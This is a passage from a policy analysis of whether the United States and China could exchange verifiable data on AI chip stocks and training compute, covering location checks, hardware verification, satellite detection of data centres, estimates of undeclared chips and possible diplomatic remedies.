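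The jump in 2023 is good evidence that Beijing will accept foreign inspectors when it would otherwise lose access to American goods. Chinese officials don't inspect American data centres in return, though they presumably would under a confidence-building agreement. End-use checks also start from shipments that BIS already knows about, so they can't find smuggled chips that are missing from the records.

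China could make the visits harder again. According to the Japanese company Timewell, a 2026 Chinese reporting scheme lists accepting a foreign government's export-control inspection without permission as a violation. The scheme concerns strategic minerals, and there is no sign it covers AI chips.

### Measuring a chip's location

Timing a chip's reply to a server at a known place can help prove where the chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, so another computer can't easily reply for it.

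A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because traffic or a deliberate detour can delay the signal. An owner can also use a fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it would over the ordinary internet, or take control of the server that measures the delay. The method doesn't work while a chip is in a warehouse or switched off.

Researchers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

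The method suits export controls because the main question there is whether a chip has left the country it was sold to. An exchange between the United States and China would require distinguishing one Chinese data centre from another, which would take many servers inside China. Given its suspicions about the H20, Beijing would probably want to run or inspect such a system itself. Huawei would have to build the same feature into its own chips.

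### Proving which hardware ran a job

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a test based on the rounding differences between types of chip. A program on an ordinary processor reproduced, to the last bit, the results of running a small language model on four types of Nvidia chip. If a developer says that an H100 produced a given answer, an inspector can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

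To run the test, the inspector needs the model's weights, the software versions and the number of requests the chip was handling at the time. Cankaya tested finished models answering questions, not training runs. The test can identify the type of chip but can't count chips or locate them, because two A100s at different cloud companies gave identical results.

Shavit designed a check for training. Software on each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. An inspector would collect these fingerprints from a random sample of chips and test whether the developer's training transcript could have produced them. With Shavit's assumptions, inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a large run within a month of its end if:

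chips inspected a year ≈ 2.4 × operations the whole stock can do in a year ÷ operations in the smallest run that counts as large

The computing power that China officially reports, 2,592 EFLOPS, could in theory perform 8.2 × 10²⁸ operations a year. If the threshold were set at the size of V4-Pro's pre-training, inspectors would have to examine about 20,000 chips a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000, so 20 people could do the work. The 90 per cent chance of detection applies to runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a fingerprint from early in a run doesn't prove that the developer exceeded the threshold. Shavit estimated that the whole world, with its much larger stock of chips, would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

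The main obstacle is that developers already own large numbers of chips without the necessary security features, and a government with unlimited access to a chip may be able to defeat those features anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that hardware-level methods are feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Scher and colleagues expect that developing versions that could resist a capable state would take two to five years.

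Baker and colleagues suggest adding devices to existing clusters, such as power meters or taps that record the data passing between chips. These need more research before rivals could rely on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner, but their value depends on how loyal staff are to whoever is cheating.

### Finding undeclared chips

Most of these methods check chips that someone has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, explicitly excludes undeclared compute. The IAEA learned how serious this gap can be in Iraq, where its inspections of individual facilities failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s.

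Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would make even the larger sites harder to find.

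The Chinese training runs in dispute were probably below this size. For the largest, Kimi K3, the top of Unemployment Labs' best-estimate range is about 6,900 H100-equivalents. A government could therefore hide a run like these at a site that satellites might miss.

Hidden clusters of 5,000 H100-equivalents would undermine a declaration of total stock much less than a promise to give notice of every large training run. If China declared 2.6 million H100-equivalents and concealed ten such clusters, its figure would be about 2 per cent too low, a much smaller error than the uncertainty in today's outside estimates. But each cluster could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about two months, so hiding them could make the promise worthless.

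## Whether China's opacity rules out compute transparency

If China declared a national stock of 1.6 million H100-equivalents today, American officials would have no reliable figure to compare it with. People who study US–China relations disagree about whether exchanging data would be worthwhile under these conditions.

### Three views of a declaration nobody can fully check

Sceptics argue that a declaration is of little use when nobody knows the true stock of chips. A country could hide half its chips, declare the other half accurately and pass every inspection of the declared sites. Sceptics tend to raise this as a reservation and not to develop it into a full argument about chips. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and "other key strategic capabilities" to be difficult in the near term, and says that verification problems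 and a lack of trust complicate talks further. The centre was writing about AI and nuclear weapons, but its reasons apply equally well to chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a milder version of the same doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones only "to the extent this is possible", because compliance is hard to verify.

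The sceptics can point to Syria's chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013 and gave them up under international supervision. Four years later, international investigators held its government responsible for an attack with the nerve agent sarin. But the declaration had also allowed inspectors to spend those years questioning Syria about the gaps in it.

Advocates of an early start on verification give uncertainty as their reason. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures that both governments could choose to use later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues made verification central to their draft treaty because the parties do not trust each other. They expect some of the necessary chip technology to take two to five years, so a government that waited for trust would lack the tools when it needed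 them.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A 1974 treaty between the two governments had set a limit for such tests, but the Americans had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the experiment had helped the two sides agree on how to measure the explosions.

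A middle group would begin with measures that don't require a full inventory. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a dialogue that is "not a negotiation at all". Each side would describe how it assesses and handles particular risks, and might promise to contact the other between meetings about anything urgent. Notice of a very large training run would fit this format, although Brookings was not writing about chips. Shavit suggested in 2023 that competitors report such runs to one another. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of the same Tsinghua centre that expects transparency to be difficult, so the two views appear compatible.

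### How much China could leave out

Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful imports and domestic production, and that smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a central estimate of 660,000.

If American officials accepted any total they could not disprove, China could leave some chips out of its declaration without being noticed. Declaring 1.2 million H100-equivalents would look suspicious, because prosecutors and journalists have alleged that nearly 300,000 were diverted. China could more plausibly declare 1.49 million, the lowest total in Epoch's range, or 1.59 million, the equivalent of its official computing figure for that date.

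Pre-training a model of V4-Pro's size takes about 6.7 million GPU-hours on H100s. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

runs a year = undeclared H100-equivalents × 8,760 ÷ 6.7 million

That comes to about one run a year for every 765 undeclared H100-equivalents.

| True total | Declared total | Undeclared | Runs of V4-Pro's size a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 million | 1.49 million | None | None |
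| 1.86 million | 1.59 million | 270,000 | About 350 |
| 1.86 million | 1.49 million | 370,000 | About 480 |
| 2.8 million | 1.59 million | 1.21 million | About 1,600 |
| 2.8 million | 1.49 million | 1.31 million | About 1,700 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every undeclared chip is used for pre-training around the clock at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, with no time spent on failed runs, experiments or serving customers. If developers used a tenth of the chips this way, the hidden stock would still support between 35 and 170 runs a year. The last two rows are also unlikely, since Epoch puts the chance that smuggling exceeded 1.6 million at only about one in twenty.

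Other assumptions make the numbers too low. The calculation treats the estimate of 1.2 million as certain, but an error of 20 per cent would add or remove 240,000. It also leaves out everything China has acquired in 2026 and whatever its companies rent abroad.

A government with 370,000 spare H100-equivalents would be more interested in training one very large model than in training V4-Pro 480 times. In 90 days, the chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, not far below the estimated 1.4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. But they would have to work together, and a single site for them would draw about 370 megawatts. A building that size would be very hard to hide from satellites.

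China could split the chips among 74 sites of 5,000 each, which satellites might miss. Each site could train a V4-Pro, but not an Astra in a useful amount of time. Even a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which data centres become easy to spot, could perform only 6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months.

The sceptics are therefore right about runs of V4-Pro's size, because outsiders have little chance of noticing an undeclared one. A promise to announce runs above 10²⁶ operations would be harder to break in secret, which supports the middle group's view. However, satellites can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are doing. China could carry out an unannounced run at a known large site, or across several small linked sites if training methods allow it.

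### The conflict between disclosure and enforcement

Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers brought in about a third of China's computing power. An honest list by type and site would show hundreds of thousands of chips that BIS never licensed. BIS could use the list to find the sellers, put the owners on the Entity List and ask Congress for tighter rules. The United States would be asking China for information while punishing the companies that the information exposed.

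The same American officials are often involved in both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In July he had said he was considering sanctions on Moonshot. BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) likewise recommends working with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The Cold War offers a precedent, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union and still exchanged missile data with it. But declaring a GB300 in Inner Mongolia would mean admitting a breach of American law, which was not true of declaring a Soviet-made missile.

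A national total is much less dangerous to declare than a detailed list. Declaring that China has 1.9 million H100-equivalents would incriminate nobody, because it wouldn't reveal which chips they are or who owns them. China already publishes something close to this in EFLOPS. It could make the figure more useful at little risk by always stating the numerical precision and whether the total covers Hong Kong and private data centres. But inspectors can't check a total without knowing which sites and chips it includes, and those details would expose companies.

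American politics makes leniency harder, because a politician who proposed to forgive the buyers of restricted chips would have a difficult time. In early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) claims that Chinese companies and the Chinese military nevertheless have $10 billion worth of restricted chips.

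### Possible remedies

#### Amnesty

The United States could promise not to punish anyone for chips that China declared by a certain date. The promise would have to cover suppliers as well as developers, and Beijing would have to forgive breaches of its own import limits. Neither government has publicly offered this.

BIS has already taken smaller steps, such as letting data centres keep chips of doubtful legality and giving those that already host Chinese companies time to apply for licences. It also treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce penalties. These measures help exporters and foreign data centres more than developers in China.

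The main objection to an amnesty is that buyers would expect another one and keep smuggling. A cut-off date in the past would help, since chips that arrived later would still be illegal, but inspectors would need to know when each chip arrived. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay called for a crackdown on smuggling. Congress is also moving towards stricter controls.

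#### A neutral recipient

China could give its data to a body barred from sharing it with BIS, such as the third party in Baker and colleagues' scheme. The joint technical body in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be less neutral, because the United States and China would each have a veto on the council that oversees it.

The draft also gives owners a new reason to hide chips. If the technical body can't be sure that chips aren't doing prohibited work, the owner must power them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. An owner who declared old H100s without the right security features could lose the use of them.

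The Trump administration is unlikely to support a new international body. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

#### Ranges instead of exact figures

A developer could report that it had between 10,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents without giving competitors a number they could use to calculate its costs. Neither government has publicly proposed such ranges for chips. The European Union uses ranges for training data, though its top range is too wide to distinguish V4-Pro from GPT-6 Astra. China's count of facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards is similar, but it would be more informative if it had several size classes and counted H100-equivalents instead of cards.

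#### Licensed sales

BIS learns about chips through licensing, without anyone having to admit wrongdoing. The Trump administration supports licensed sales of the H200. Bessent complained on 20 November of a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His complaint is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that Beijing's import limits were holding up chips that companies had already ordered.

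Amodei rejects this approach and has asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China at all. His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not squander it. Licensing also gives no information about chips already in China.

Scher and Thiergart describe a multilateral version in which members of an agreement would share a list of controlled countries, and sales to those countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority. They think it would be hard to protect the agreement against a member that later decided to break it.

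#### How the remedy depends on the reason for silence

| Remedy | If developers fear sanctions | If they are protecting commercial secrets | If the state wants secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Removes the main reason for silence if it covers suppliers | Little effect | Little effect without Beijing's consent |
| Neutral recipient | Helps if BIS can't see the data | Helps, because rivals can't see the data | Depends on whether Beijing trusts the recipient |
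| Ranges | Help if developers can leave out chip types | Help | May be acceptable, since Beijing already publishes totals |
| Licensed sales | Give developers chips that are safe to name | BIS learns the numbers but the public doesn't | Work only as far as Beijing allows imports |

The timing of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's silence suggests they feared sanctions. If so, an amnesty would do the most to change their behaviour, but it is also the hardest remedy to get through Congress. Reporting ranges would be the easiest remedy to accept under any of the three explanations, but it would also give the other side the least information.

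### Chinese objections

Chinese critics see American proposals for AI cooperation as a way to preserve an American lead. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof of the pursuit of "technological hegemony". Stan reports that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang criticised Amodei for seeking cooperation with China while trying to restrict its chips. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate about slowing AI want to contain China.

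The objection also applies to an exchange of compute data, though they were not discussing one. China has much less computing power than the United States, so it has more to fear from exposure. Epoch puts its central smuggling estimate at roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. China's 1.86 million would be 8 or 9 per cent of that. An exact figure for China's stock would help American officials judge how well their controls were working and what to restrict next.

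Hiding weakness can also harm the country that does it. Around 1960 the Soviet Union concealed how few long-range missiles it had, and many Americans believed it was far ahead. This "missile gap" helped justify a large American build-up. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles. An overestimate of China's chips could provoke a similar reaction.

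Chinese officials could also object that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose just as little about their compute, and that the United States publishes no national total. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The US government would probably need new reporting rules before it could offer China equivalent data.

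Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. This might reassure Americans who trust the evaluators, but it gives Beijing no information about the company's chips.

#### The dispute over chip tracking

Beijing also suspects that American chips could send back information about their users. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

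Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued a few days later that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 could track its users or shut itself down.

But the suspicion had some basis. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. These devices were separate from the chips, so they don't support the claim about the H20, but they do show that American officials were willing to track hardware without telling the buyer.

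The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks, which don't need a kill switch. But a Chinese data centre operator that installed Nvidia's software to run these checks would have to trust that the software did nothing else. Chinese engineers could inspect the code, or the two countries could develop it together, though Beijing might still worry about later updates.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further and let the technical body restrict how chips operate, for example by limiting the precision of the numbers they process. The restrictions would apply to American chips too, but Chinese officials who objected to a suspected backdoor in the H20 would be unlikely to welcome them. Exchanging totals or giving notice of large training runs would not require tracking.

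### Official talks and the proposals to pace AI

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. The newsletter AI Safety China noted that much of the dialogue's agenda and format was still unclear.

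Xi's visit to Washington in September produced some further agreements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

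Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Their disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

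None of the outcomes that Xinhua and Bessent described includes data on chip stocks or training compute. One reason may be that diplomats find AI safety easier to discuss when they keep it separate from chip exports. An analyst quoted in The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) thought separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere. Keeping the topics separate works for an incident hotline, but officials could hardly discuss how many chips each country has without also discussing how China obtained its chips.

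Bureaucracy is another obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise further steps. An exchange of compute data would also need to involve export-control agencies, whose priorities differ from those of the agencies responsible for AI safety.

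The American proposals to pace AI development barely cover compute data either. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. None of these is a requirement to declare chips, though regulators might need figures on training compute to enforce a speed limit. IFP's recommendation to prepare verification measures with China comes closest to covering compute data.

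Chinese experts have mostly objected to slowing AI development. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, an adviser to the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wanted regulation to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. Beijing does take some AI risks seriously. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay by China's minister of state security that listed six risks, including a threat to the political regime.

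An exchange of compute data would not require either country to slow down, so these objections don't rule it out. But if American officials presented it as part of a plan to pace AI development, Beijing would probably see it as a first step towards limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to decide on tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
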